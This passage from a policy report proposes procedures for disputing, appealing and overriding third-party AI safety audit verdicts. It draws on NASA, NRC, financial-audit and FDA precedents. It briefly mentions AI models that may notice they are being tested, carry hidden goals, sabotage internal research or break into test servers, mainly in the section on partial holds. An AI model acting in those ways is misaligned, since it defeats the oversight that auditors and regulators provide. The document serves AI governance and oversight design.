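On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. After NASA managers challenged this advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The officials who made the final launch decision had not heard about the engineers' objections.

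Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that it had been up to them to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. Normally, the people who want to launch have to show that it is safe. The engineers had too little evidence to prove this, and their comparison of temperature and O-ring damage left out the flights without damage. With those flights included, all four launches below 65°F had damaged joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at Challenger's launch temperature had been at least 13%.

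A dissent procedure should therefore require a specific reason to doubt the verdict, not proof of danger, and should give the scientist time and help to analyse the evidence. Whoever wants to release the model must then show that it meets the agreed safety standard despite the objection. The same rule applies when a company scientist thinks an auditor's warning is exaggerated, because the scientist is then claiming that the model is safe enough. The company only has to show that the risk is within the agreed limit, since nobody can remove every doubt about a model.

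### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, gives its staff two formal routes. They can refuse to concur with a document that is still in draft, or file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. NRC (2023) describes how the second route works:

1. The employee normally talks to a supervisor first. If that fails, they file a form describing the position they dispute, their own view, its importance for safety and what could happen if the agency ignores it. They can also suggest reviewers.
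2. A programme manager decides, ideally within ten business days, whether the dissent qualifies. The manager may also try to settle it informally.
3. A panel of normally three people reviews the dissent, including one from the employee's list if there is one. Panel members should have no authority over the employee and, as far as possible, no part in forming the disputed position.
4. The panel and the employee agree on a written summary of the issues. The panel can examine records and interview people, but should ignore the employee's motives and qualifications.
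5. The panel reports to the head of the office that produced the disputed document. That person makes the decision and must explain it in writing, but does not have to follow the panel's advice.
6. The employee can appeal within 15 business days to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

Employees can do all this during working hours. Someone who wants confidentiality can file through a manager acting as a go-between, but the programme does not accept fully anonymous dissents. Contractors can file a dissent but cannot appeal.

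The procedure's main weakness is that the person who decides runs the office under criticism. That person also has the final say over which parts of the file the NRC publishes. A 2008 case shows how much one official could control. An NRC employee had objected to how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue about whether debris from a broken pipe could clog a reactor's emergency cooling system. The director of the NRC's reactor office appointed the three reviewers himself (Leeds, 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). In July 2009, he sent the executive director his own statement of views on the employee's appeal (NRC, 2010). The agency released the case file in June 2010, almost 19 months after he appointed the panel.

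The 2023 rules improve panel selection because the head of the office now shares the choice with the dissenter, the programme manager and the director of enforcement. The head of the office still makes the decision itself.

#### How quickly it works

NRC staff make thousands of decisions a year and use the two routes about ten times or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It is much harder to find out how often a dissent changes a decision. POGO found few public success stories from any agency's dissent channel. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, raised concerns about cracks in steam generator tubes in the early 1990s and had a partial success in 2001, when a group of the NRC's outside advisers agreed with some of his points.

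The agency has known for years that it answers too slowly. In NRC (2002), a review panel recommended a 120-day limit, but by 2023 the target was 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal. At a June 2025 workshop described by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), former commissioners, senior leaders and staff were still discussing how to improve the process.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target to between 11 and 21 business days. Reviewers now work on a dissent full time instead of adding it to their usual duties. Staff also rank each dissent by its importance for safety and check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. Nuclear News reports that two trials averaged 7.5 business days, but both involved draft documents. The trials are weak evidence that a panel can properly review an established position in 21 days, when the earlier rules gave it 75 just to write its report.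 Ranking dissents early is also risky, because someone has to judge how much a problem matters before anyone has investigated it.

AI audits cannot use the old timetable of 135 business days, which is about 189 calendar days. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so the company might replace the disputed model before the scientist got an answer.

#### What the staff think of it

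*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reports that an NRC process specialist collected more than 400 concerns about the two routes. Dissenters worried mostly about whether the process reached the right answer, while the managers who decided cases worried mostly about how much work it took. The agency's records confirmed the complaints about delay but contained no data for testing the others.

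Surveys of the whole workforce give a mixed picture. In 2015, 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone who met a negative reaction for raising a differing view in the past year. David Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reported these figures in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) and argued that the NRC would not tolerate such results at a nuclear plant. The agency's own study, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded more cautiously that fear of reprisal may stop employees from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show reprisal to be pervasive.

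The surveys of dissenters are too small to settle this. Lochbaum infers that nine people answered in 2013 and perhaps only one in 2016. An AI company would have the same problem. It should ask all its scientists whether they have disagreed with a verdict and kept quiet, because a survey of dissenters misses the people the procedure has failed most.

### NASA's separate technical authority

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry because foam had damaged its wing at launch. During the flight, engineers had asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The investigators found that engineers had once again had to prove that there was a danger. They recommended an independent technical authority, which NASA then set up, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*.

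NASA now has two chains of command. Programme managers are responsible for carrying out a mission within its budget and schedule, while technical authorities are responsible for the technical requirements in engineering, safety and health. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a technical authority's instruction about its own requirements binds the programme manager, who can accept it or ask for a review higher up both chains. A manager who is behind schedule therefore cannot waive a safety requirement just by outranking the engineer who insists on it.

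At NASA, anyone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can file a formal dissent and take it as far as the Administrator (NASA, 2023). The training slides in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* list three conditions: the disagreement must have a sound rationale, it must be important enough for higher-level managers to decide, and the person must specifically ask NASA to record and resolve it. Merely preferring another option is not enough. The two sides normally write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that, which makes it harder for one manager to suppress the dispute.

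The separation is incomplete. According to NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, the project manager must sometimes agree to the appointment of the engineer who will hold technical authority over the project. Both chains also end with the same Administrator, who wants missions to fly.

It is hard to tell how well the system works. NASA says that many dissents have led to improvements, but Harrison found that the agency had no measure of performance beyond questions in its staff surveys. The structure is still worth copying. An AI company could give its head of safety authority over safety requirements, so that the head of product could not waive one. A chief executive who overruled the head of safety would have to give the board written reasons.

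### A procedure for disputed AI verdicts

The procedure below is run by a dissent officer, combines features of the two agencies' systems, and gives the scientist an answer within 20 working days. The supervisory body should appoint the officer or, if there is no such body, the board's independent committee should. The company's managers should not be able to dismiss the officer.

1. **Written statement.** The scientist quotes the conclusion they dispute, explains what is wrong with it and says what evidence could change their mind. They also disclose any shares in the company and whether a manager asked them to write the dissent.
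2. **Acknowledgement.** Within two days the officer confirms receipt and checks only that the objection is specific and could affect the verdict or a decision based on it. If the officer rejects it, the scientist gets written reasons and the dissent stays on file.
3. **Access to the evidence.** By day five the company and the auditor give the scientist the records behind the disputed conclusion. The company also preserves the model version and logs. If the scientist may not see a record, a reviewer with clearance reads it and answers the scientist's questions as far as the rules allow.
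4. **Outside review.** The scientist and the auditor each choose one reviewer from a list that the supervisory body has approved, and the officer draws a third at random to chair the panel. No reviewer may work for the auditor or report to anyone involved in the dispute. They work on it full time, starting with a summary of the issues that both sides accept.
5. **Reasoned answer.** The panel reports by day 15. By day 20 the auditor must answer a dissent against the verdict, and the board committee must answer one against the company's decision. Anyone who rejects the panel's advice has to explain why in writing.
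6. **Record.** The auditor attaches the dissent and the answer to the verdict. The scientist decides whether to be named in the published version, and any redactions go through the same review as other redactions in the audit.
7. **Report to the board and regulator.** The officer sends both of them the unredacted file, along with a quarterly list of every dissent, including those that the officer rejected or the scientist withdrew.

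The US Food and Drug Administration requires managers who reject a recommendation to explain why in a memo, according to Harrison. In the dissent procedure for AI audits, the panel cannot change the verdict, because a company could otherwise use its own scientists to overrule an auditor. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. Scientists who remain dissatisfied can appeal, and a separate rule has to determine whether the disputed release waits during the appeal.

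If the scientist believes the danger is too immediate for a 20-day wait, the officer should tell the board and the regulator the same day. The NRC has a similar rule for dissents about an immediate threat to public health or safety.

Reviewing a dispute would cost little compared with an audit. If three reviewers each spent ten days on a dispute at $2,000 a day, the review would cost $60,000, while an audit at the second assurance level costs a million dollars or more.

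The procedure also has to account for the parties' unequal resources. Company scientists who challenge a warning have colleagues, computing power and sometimes lawyers to help them, while a scientist who challenges a clearance may be working alone against an employer who wants to release the model. The officer should therefore be able to pay for a few days of outside technical help, and the company should give the scientist working time to prepare the case.

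### Disagreement inside the audit team

Auditors can also disagree among themselves, and a published verdict may not show it. In accounting, the PCAOB's standards require the audit file to record disagreements within the team about the final conclusions on significant matters, and how the team resolved them. A member who still disagrees should document that. Inspectors can then read the objection even if the lead auditor overruled it.

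The other rule requires approval from a second reviewer who did not work on the audit. This reviewer must have enough seniority and expertise to challenge the lead partner, and may not have led either of the client's two previous audits. The reviewer examines the team's significant judgements, including those about its independence from the client. The firm may not let the client use the audit opinion until the reviewer approves it. International standards also require the firm to settle differences of opinion before it dates its report.

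AI auditors could adopt both rules without waiting for legislation. The second reviewer would need access to the same confidential evidence as the team. If the team is isolated from its colleagues, as METR's is at Anthropic, the contract would have to allow for the reviewer's access in advance. A small auditor could hire a reviewer from another organisation, as long as the audited company had no say in the choice.

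A reviewer from the same firm may share the firm's fear of losing the client, so the reviewer's approval does not prove that the verdict is right. The duty to settle disagreements before publication can also pressure a junior team member to give way. Financial audit opinions normally do not disclose that a team member disagreed, but AI verdicts should, because they depend so much on judgement. The verdict could include a short minority opinion, as court judgments do, with the dissenter's reasons and estimate of the risk.

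### What AI companies offer their own staff

AI companies have channels for reporting misconduct and committees for reviewing risk, but neither is a procedure for scientific dissent. The table shows the main arrangements in company policies published in 2024 and 2025. Companies revise these policies often, so a designer should check the current versions.

| Company | Where staff can take a concern | Who reviews or decides on dangerous models |
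|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its main safety policy; board members receive reports about that officer's own conduct | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| OpenAI | Managers, human resources, legal or compliance staff, or an anonymous hotline | An internal Safety Advisory Group advises, senior leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them |
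| Google DeepMind | Google's general channels, including managers, human resources and a compliance helpline | Internal safety and responsibility councils review the response when a model reaches a warning threshold |

None of these policies gives a scientist a specific right to challenge an outside auditor's verdict and receive a reasoned answer. Anthropic's channel is for suspected breaches of its safety policy, but an auditor can misread a test and clear a model without anyone at Anthropic breaching that policy. OpenAI's channel covers a wider range of concerns, including safety, but a person who handles complaints about misconduct may be unable to judge whether a model recognised that it was being tested. The safety committees have technical expertise, but their members may already have taken a position on the model.

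California's SB 53 adds another channel. Since January 2026, it has required the largest frontier developers to let staff who manage catastrophic risks anonymously report a specific and substantial danger. The company must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A scientist could use this channel to warn about a model that an auditor had cleared, but only if the scientist feared a catastrophe. The channel doesn't help a scientist who thinks an auditor's warning is wrong, and the company doesn't have to answer the scientific argument in its monthly updates.

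The easiest improvement would be to add disputed audits to the existing channels and send them to the dissent officer. The company's internal auditors could then check whether the procedure works. Gomez and colleagues list safety committees, escalation routes and the power to override safety controls among the subjects an internal audit could cover. They rate such reviews as cheaper than model tests and slower to go out of date.

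Embedded evaluators and contractors should also be able to use the procedure, since they may see problems that employees have got used to. The company should let them take a dissent to appeal, which the NRC does not. Outside review matters more to them because an employer can drop a contractor more easily than an employee.

### Scientists outside the company

An academic who doubts a published audit has no standing inside the company and usually no access to the evidence. The simplest remedy is a 30-day comment period after publication. The auditor could then answer the comments that might change the verdict. To keep this manageable, it could group similar comments and ignore any that do not identify a particular claim. The verdict should take effect in the meantime, or anyone could delay a warning by commenting on it.

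Outsiders also need a way to ask for data. Often the auditor can release test scores without revealing the questions, or a sample of transcripts with dangerous details removed. If the data must stay secret, an outside scientist can send the auditor an analysis to run and get back the result. For example, Ryan Greenblatt could propose a different way to use the redacted Anthropic data to calculate AI's effect on research speed, and METR could publish the answer as a range. The supervisory body should hear complaints about refused requests, since an auditor has little reason to help someone prove it wrong.

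Scientists need less cooperation to replicate an audit when the model is public. Suppose an auditor reports that a model broke into a test server in 3 of 100 attempts, and an outside scientist finds that it succeeded in 9 of 100. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten. If each ran 400 attempts and got the same 3% and 9%, a gap at least that large would appear by chance less than one time in a thousand. The scientist therefore needs to run enough attempts and use the auditor's prompts, tools and time limits. The company may also have changed the public model since the audit, so a different result does not always mean the auditor made a mistake.

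An outsider with a result like this should be able to submit it as a dissent. The officer can judge it as they would an employee's, by whether it is specific and could affect the verdict. Outsiders have no right to the company's secrets, but the panel can compare their results with the confidential evidence and say whether the objection holds.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

A company may cite a lack of dissents as proof that its scientists agree with the auditors. If a serious disagreement arises over one verdict in ten, the chance of no dissents on 20 verdicts is 12% (0.9 to the power of 20), even if everyone speaks up. On 40 verdicts it falls to 1.5%, so a long silence deserves investigation. Harrison warns against using the number of dissents as a measure of success, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. More dissents might mean worse audits or more trust in the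 procedure. An anonymous survey can help tell these apart by asking scientists whether they had objections they did not file, and why.

Withdrawn dissents are also ambiguous, because an informal conversation may have resolved the problem or a manager may have persuaded the scientist to give up. When an employee withdraws a dissent, the NRC keeps the file for internal use and does not post it on the programme's website. A better rule would have the dissent officer privately ask each scientist why they withdrew and report the totals to the supervisory body.

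Late answers are easier to detect. The officer should publish both the median and the longest time to an answer, because one urgent dissent left open for months may barely change the median. The officer should also publish how many answers came after the company had acted on the disputed verdict. A procedure that takes a median of 18 days is of little use if the company usually releases the model ten days after a dissent is filed.

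Whoever checks the procedure should also check who chose the reviewers. If the auditor or manager under criticism picked them, that person may have left out the people most likely to object. Other warning signs are that the same reviewers appear in most cases or that panels nearly always support the same side. Neither pattern proves bias, since one side may usually be right, so the supervisory body should have new reviewers re-examine a random sample of closed cases.

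Finally, people can use dissents to delay a decision. A company that dislikes a warning could have five scientists file similar objections one after another, which would take 100 working days at 20 days each. The officer should combine dissents about the same claim into one review with one deadline. The officer should also refuse a repeated objection unless it contains significant new information, as the NRC does. Refusing repeated objections can also silence a scientist whom an earlier panel wrongly dismissed. If the scientist disputes the refusal, someone who did not serve on that panel should decide whether the information is new.

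## Deciding an appeal and what happens in the meantime

A scientist whose dissent fails, or a company that receives a warning, may think the verdict is wrong. Someone else then has to decide whether the verdict stands and whether the company may continue the disputed training or release during the appeal.

The rules should separate correcting a draft, appealing a final verdict and overriding a verdict that stands. In an override, someone with authority over the model acts against the verdict without changing it. If the rules don't keep these stages separate, a company can present a complaint about tone as a factual correction, or a decision to take a risk as a finding that the risk is small. The table lists suggestions for who should be responsible for each stage.

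| Stage | Who may start it | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a draft | The company, or a scientist whose evidence the draft uses | The auditor | 10 working days |
| Appealing a final verdict | The company, a scientist whose dissent failed, or the regulator | A panel that took no part in the audit or the dissent | 5 working days to file, 20 to decide |
| Overriding a verdict | The company's chief executive | The regulator or, until one has the power, the board's independent committee | 10 working days; the override expires after 90 days |

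### Correcting a draft

Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to preliminary conclusions, all at fixed points in the audit. Its objections would go on record, in the final report where appropriate, so that readers could see how the auditor dealt with them. An opinion piece in the Financial Express similarly argues that "correcting facts is not editorial control" but that a dispute over wording should never suppress a finding.

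A correction should identify a statement that can be proved false from a record, such as a claim that the model broke into the server in five runs when it did so in three. A company's opinion that the conclusion is alarmist isn't grounds for a correction, but the company can publish it as a response.

Companies will mostly correct mistakes in the draft that make them look bad. The auditor should therefore also send the relevant passages, in confidence, to the scientists whose evidence the draft uses, because they may catch mistakes in the company's favor. For example, if the draft says "the monitoring system worked throughout," an engineer may remember that it was off for a week.

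### Who should hear an appeal

A second auditor with the same access is the best judge of whether the first ran a test badly, because the second can rerun it. But the company should not choose the second auditor. Suppose each auditor misses 20% of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent. A company that could ask three auditors and use the most favourable verdict would get a dangerous model cleared 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). There should therefore be only one appeal, the supervisory body should choose who hears it, and both verdicts should be public.

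An arbitrator is a private judge whose decision both sides agree in advance to accept. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disagreements that the normal review cannot resolve, as long as it does not significantly delay the audit. They do not say who would appoint the arbitrator or what the arbitrator could change. Arbitration can be fast; under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator normally has 15 days to make an order.

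Arbitration suits disputes about the contract, such as whether the company delivered the promised records, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model is dangerous. The company and the auditor are the only parties, hearings are usually private, and American courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision because of a factual mistake. An arbitrator might also be tempted to settle on "moderate" risk when one side argues for "low" and the other for "high", whatever the evidence supports. The contract should let the arbitrator decide access, scope, deadlines and payment, but not change the verdict.

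A panel of specialists is better at judging whether a test measured the right thing or whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The supervisory body should investigate misconduct, such as an auditor's undisclosed shares in the company, and could declare a verdict invalid because of it. It should not write a replacement verdict, because it would then have to inspect its own work. A court can check whether everyone stayed within their legal powers and followed a fair procedure. Judges can suspend a decision within days in an emergency, but a full case may continue after the model is no longer in use.

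The default should be a panel of three specialists appointed by the supervisory body, with the power to have a second auditor rerun a test. An appeal would need at least one of these grounds:

- a factual error that could change the verdict
- significant evidence that the auditor did not have or ignored
- a conflict of interest that the auditor failed to disclose
- a conclusion that the evidence does not support

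The panel could uphold the verdict, narrow it, withdraw it or order more testing. It should reject an appeal whose only argument is that the risk is worth taking, because that is a request for an override.

### What AI laws provide

The European Union's AI Act has the clearest right of appeal, but it covers only the notified bodies that check certain high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a body that finds a certified system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, restrict or withdraw the system's certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons, and an appeal procedure against its decisions "shall be available". The article does not specify who must provide that procedure or how quickly it must work. An older EU product directive, reproduced in *Notification of Conformity Assessment Bodies*, makes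 member states responsible for providing an appeal procedure. Neither provision lets anyone appeal against an outside evaluator's verdict on a general-purpose model.

California's new laws protect auditors better than the people who disagree with them. Under AB 1405, an auditor facing removal from the state register can contest it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, according to CalMatters, but an honest mistake about a model may not count as misconduct. The law has no procedure for a company or scientist to appeal a verdict. It does require the auditor to tell the company about any material gaps in the evidence and anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess, which would help an appeal panel if California created one. SB 813 has no appeal procedure either, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit, both sides can still dispute the auditor's findings,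 since the audit is not conclusive.

Illinois will need an answer sooner, because its audits are compulsory. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts annual audits in 2028 and contains no appeal procedure. A company has 30 days from receiving the audit report to publish it with redactions. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company could therefore contest an auditor's finding in court if the Attorney General sued over it, but a scientist who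 thought the auditor too lenient could not bring a case under the act.

Under the federal FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would license auditors, and each very large developer would have to retain one. The auditor would assess whether the company achieves "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). An earlier draft would have let auditors refer violations to the US Attorney General and participating states. The summary of that draft, Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, lists grounds for revoking an auditor's licence but mentions no appeal against an audit. Congress should include an appeal in any such law, since companies and auditors will disagree about what is "acceptable".

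### The ethics-board rule

At American universities and hospitals, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. The board includes scientists and at least one non-scientist. The institution can overrule the board's approval of a study but not its refusal. If the board refuses a study, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond.

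Applied to AI, this rule would let a company withhold any model, but not release one the auditor refused to clear. It rightly puts the burden on the company, because a mistaken clearance would mostly harm outsiders. A refusal also need not be final. A researcher can change a rejected study and resubmit it, and a company could similarly add safeguards to a model.

The rule is easier to evade when researchers can choose among boards. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, revealed that it had invented a medical device company and sent a plan for a risky study to three commercial boards. Two refused and one approved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had considered making researchers disclose earlier refusals, but dropped the idea in 2006 because it found little sign that researchers were commonly shopping for a board that would approve their study.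 An AI company could shop for an auditor more easily if auditors never learned about each other's refusals.

### Disclosure when a company changes auditor

Companies listed in the United States that change their financial auditor must report the change to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days and state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. They must also disclose disagreements from roughly the past two years that were serious enough for the auditor to mention in its report if left unresolved, including those that were later settled. The company must ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and publish the letter.

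The company may also have to disclose that it consulted the new auditor before the change about how to treat a particular transaction or what opinion the auditor might give. Investors can then see when a company argued with one auditor about its revenue and hired another that had already suggested a more convenient answer.

An AI version should require the same report, and the audit contract should let the former auditor reply despite any confidentiality clause. The rule should also cover a company that ends an audit without hiring a new auditor. A listed company cannot do this because it needs audited accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. Adding past auditors and their unresolved disagreements would make opinion shopping easier to spot.

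Disclosure does not stop a company from changing auditors, and former auditors may avoid a public quarrel that could put off other clients. Disclosure works best when somebody acts on it. If a company changes auditors after a warning, the supervisory body could automatically recheck the new auditor's first audit.

### The approval of aducanumab

In November 2020 the FDA consulted a committee of outside advisers about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The company had stopped two large trials early because they seemed unlikely to succeed. A later analysis found a benefit at the high dose in one trial but not in the other. When the FDA asked whether it was reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten advisers voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain.

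The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 through a faster route for serious diseases, reasoning that the drug removed amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It required Biogen to run another trial. Three FDA advisers resigned. In December 2022 a congressional investigation criticised the FDA's unusually close collaboration with Biogen. By then Medicare had severely limited its coverage of the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug, saying the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

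The approval was lawful because the committee only advises, and the FDA published its reasons. Its theory about amyloid also had some merit, since later trials found that two similar drugs modestly slowed patients' decline. But the FDA approved the drug on a basis it had not asked the committee to judge, which was the worst feature of the override. An AI company could do something similar if the auditor rejected its claim that "the model cannot help build a weapon" and it switched to claiming that "our filters will stop it." The new claim may be true, but the company should have to submit it to the auditor before relying on it.

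### When to hold a release

A hold is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the expected cost of a needless delay. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, C the cost of delaying a safe model and L the harm from releasing a dangerous one, the company should hold when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

The threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, if the harm would be 20 times the loss from delay, and 1/11, or 9.1%, if it would be ten times the loss.

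In the earlier calculation with two opinions, the chance of danger was 15.8% when only the auditor warned and 6.6% when only the scientist did. Suppose a four-week hold on a safe model costs $50 million, including what users lose by waiting.

| Chance of danger | Harm if dangerous | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of holding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | $1 billion | $158 million | $42 million | Hold |
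| 15.8% | $500 million | $79 million | $42 million | Hold |
| 6.6% | $1 billion | $66 million | $47 million | Hold |
| 6.6% | $500 million | $33 million | $47 million | Continue |

With the auditor's warning, a hold is the better choice at either level of harm. With only the scientist's warning, whether to hold depends on how bad the harm would be. The company should not set that figure alone, because it bears much of C while other people suffer most of L. The regulator could publish ratios for broad types of danger in advance, such as 20 for large cyberattacks.

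Slow appeals make holds harder to justify. If the review took nine weeks instead of four and the cost rose in proportion, a needless hold would cost $112.5 million, and the chance of a $1 billion harm needed to justify a hold would rise from 4.8% to 10.1%. A 6.6% chance would justify waiting for a four-week review but not for a nine-week one.

The formula also assumes that the hold would prevent all of the harm. If the appeal panel would wrongly clear half of the dangerous models, waiting for its decision prevents only half of the expected harm. A ratio of 20 then has the same effect as a ratio of 10, and the threshold rises to 9.1%. Unless the panel investigates seriously, a hold mostly just causes delay.

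### Where the threshold fails

**Unbounded harm.** The threshold shrinks towards zero as the possible harm grows. If someone argues that a model could cause $50 trillion in damage, a $50 million delay is worthwhile even if the chance of that damage is one in a million. No existing test can distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in a thousand, so whoever imagined the largest catastrophe would win every dispute. For dangers such as human extinction, officials should set a limit beforehand and specify what evidence a company needs to show that it meets the limit. They should delay the release if that evidence is missing, even if the formula favours going ahead.

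**Disputed probabilities.** The auditor may put the chance of danger at 15% and the scientist at 2%. With a threshold of 4.8%, the auditor would hold the release and the scientist would continue. The panel only needs to decide whether the chance is above or below the threshold. If the estimates were 15% and 6%, both sides would favour a hold and could leave the rest of the argument for the appeal. If the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, each panel member could write down a separate estimate, and the chair could use the median. The estimates could all be poor, so the chair should publish the range.

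A hold prevents less harm if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model. If 80% of the harm would happen anyway, a ratio of 20 falls to four and the threshold for a hold rises to 20%, so a 15.8% chance of danger would not justify one. This argument is sometimes right, but every company has a reason to make it. A company that relies on it should have to show that the rival's model has the same disputed ability and is close to release. The better remedy is for the regulator to hold both models, which a private auditor working for one company cannot do. Losing customers to a rival should count for little in C, because much of the company's loss is the rival's gain.

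### Partial holds and time limits

Many disputes concern one ability or one use of a model, so the company rarely has to stop everything. The hold should cover whatever could cause the disputed harm before the appeal ends.

| Disputed danger | What should stop | What can usually continue |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public, such as help with cyberattacks | Access to the disputed ability, or the public release if the company cannot isolate it | Use by vetted testers |
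| Theft of the model | Copying it to new servers | Use on servers that the auditor has checked |
| Hidden goals | Internal use with access to code, money or the internet | Isolated safety tests |
| Abilities that may emerge during training | Training beyond the last saved version | Tests of that version |

Delaying a model's public release during an appeal may not address the risk in dispute. If a scientist thinks the model may sabotage the company's own research, most of the danger remains while the model writes code inside the company. The rules should be strictest for publishing a model's weights, because the company can switch off its own service but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

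An automatic hold for every appeal would let anyone delay a product by filing a form, while no automatic hold would let the company make the appeal pointless by releasing the model the same day. A compromise could work as follows:

1. When someone files an eligible dissent or appeal, the company may not take any disputed step that it cannot reverse for the next three working days.
2. Within those three days, the chair of the panel applies the threshold, decides what to hold and gives short written reasons.
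3. The hold lasts until the panel decides, but no longer than 20 working days. Days on which the company owes the panel records do not count.
4. If the panel needs longer, only the regulator can extend the hold, once, for up to 20 working days. In a voluntary scheme, the board's independent committee has that power.

While the appeal is open, the auditor should mark the verdict "under appeal". A warning should stay in force while the company appeals. Otherwise the company could suspend any warning for a month just by objecting.

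A dissent followed by an appeal could take 45 working days, or about nine weeks, which is more than half the usual time between major model releases. To save time, the appeal panel should start from the dissent panel's file and hear only the points still in dispute.

### Should auditors have a veto?

An auditor with a veto could stop a release by refusing to clear it. Supporters can point out that a company that stands to earn billions from a model will find reasons to disregard advice. METR had no say over the release of the early models it tested, and its published terms with Anthropic do not give it a say now. Under the ethics-board rule, a veto has worked for years without halting research. A veto would also make companies provide evidence promptly, because they could not release anything until the auditor was satisfied.

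However, an auditor has no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Private auditors could become too cautious, since people would blame them for a catastrophe but rarely for blocking a useful product. They could also become too lenient, because a company has far more reason to pressure, flatter or replace an auditor who can block a release than one who can only criticise it. With so few auditors, one organisation's mistaken method could also block releases at several companies at once.

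False alarms can also make permanent vetoes do more harm than they prevent. The auditor in the earlier calculation warned about 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. If 5% of 10,000 systems are dangerous, that auditor would block 400 dangerous systems and 950 safe ones. Suppose a dangerous system does 20 times as much harm as a short delay. Temporary holds would then prevent harm equal to 8,000 delays, while delaying 950 safe systems. If blocking a safe system permanently does 30 times as much harm as delaying it, permanent vetoes would do harm equal to 28,500 delays to prevent the same harm.

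These invented numbers illustrate why an auditor should be able to delay a release but not ban it. The auditor could impose a hold of up to 20 working days by giving written reasons. After that, the model would stay on hold only if a regulator agreed or if it exceeded a limit officials had already set. The company could appeal during the hold but could not end it alone. The regulator needs legal power for this, such as the shutdown powers California's advisers recommended in November. Until it has that power, companies could write the auditor's temporary veto into the audit contract.

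### Overriding a verdict

Sometimes a release is justified even when the auditor's warning is correct. A model that is good at finding security flaws could help criminals, but might also be the quickest way to repair hospital systems already under attack. The auditor can estimate the danger, but a public official should weigh it against the benefit to the hospitals.

The override should therefore come from the regulator. Under a voluntary scheme, the board's independent committee is the best available substitute, although its members have a duty to the company. At least two-thirds of them should have to agree, and nobody whose pay depends on the release should vote. The committee should meet the auditor and any dissenting scientist without managers present.

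Whoever overrides a verdict should publish the reasons before the release. They should include:

- the verdict and any dissent, quoted in the author's own words
- whether the decision-maker rejects the finding or accepts it and thinks the risk worth taking
- the estimated chance and size of the harm, and who would suffer it
- the benefit that cannot wait for more safeguards or testing
- the conditions of the release, and the evidence that would end it
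- how each member voted

Some details will have to stay secret, but the regulator should receive the full version. A response such as "We considered the auditor's concerns and are confident in our safeguards" would not be enough, because it addresses neither the finding nor the size of the risk.

An override should end after 90 days, or immediately if the company substantially changes the model or a serious incident occurs. Before renewing it, the decision-maker should have to compare what happened with the predictions in the published reasons. Three months without an incident would not prove that the auditor was wrong about a rare danger, so renewal should also depend on whether the company met the override's conditions.

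A company needs nobody's permission to hold back a model that an auditor has cleared. A regulator who blocks the release of such a model should publish the same kind of reasons, because officials can also misuse a safety power to punish a company or help its rival.

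## Protecting scientists who dissent or speak to auditors

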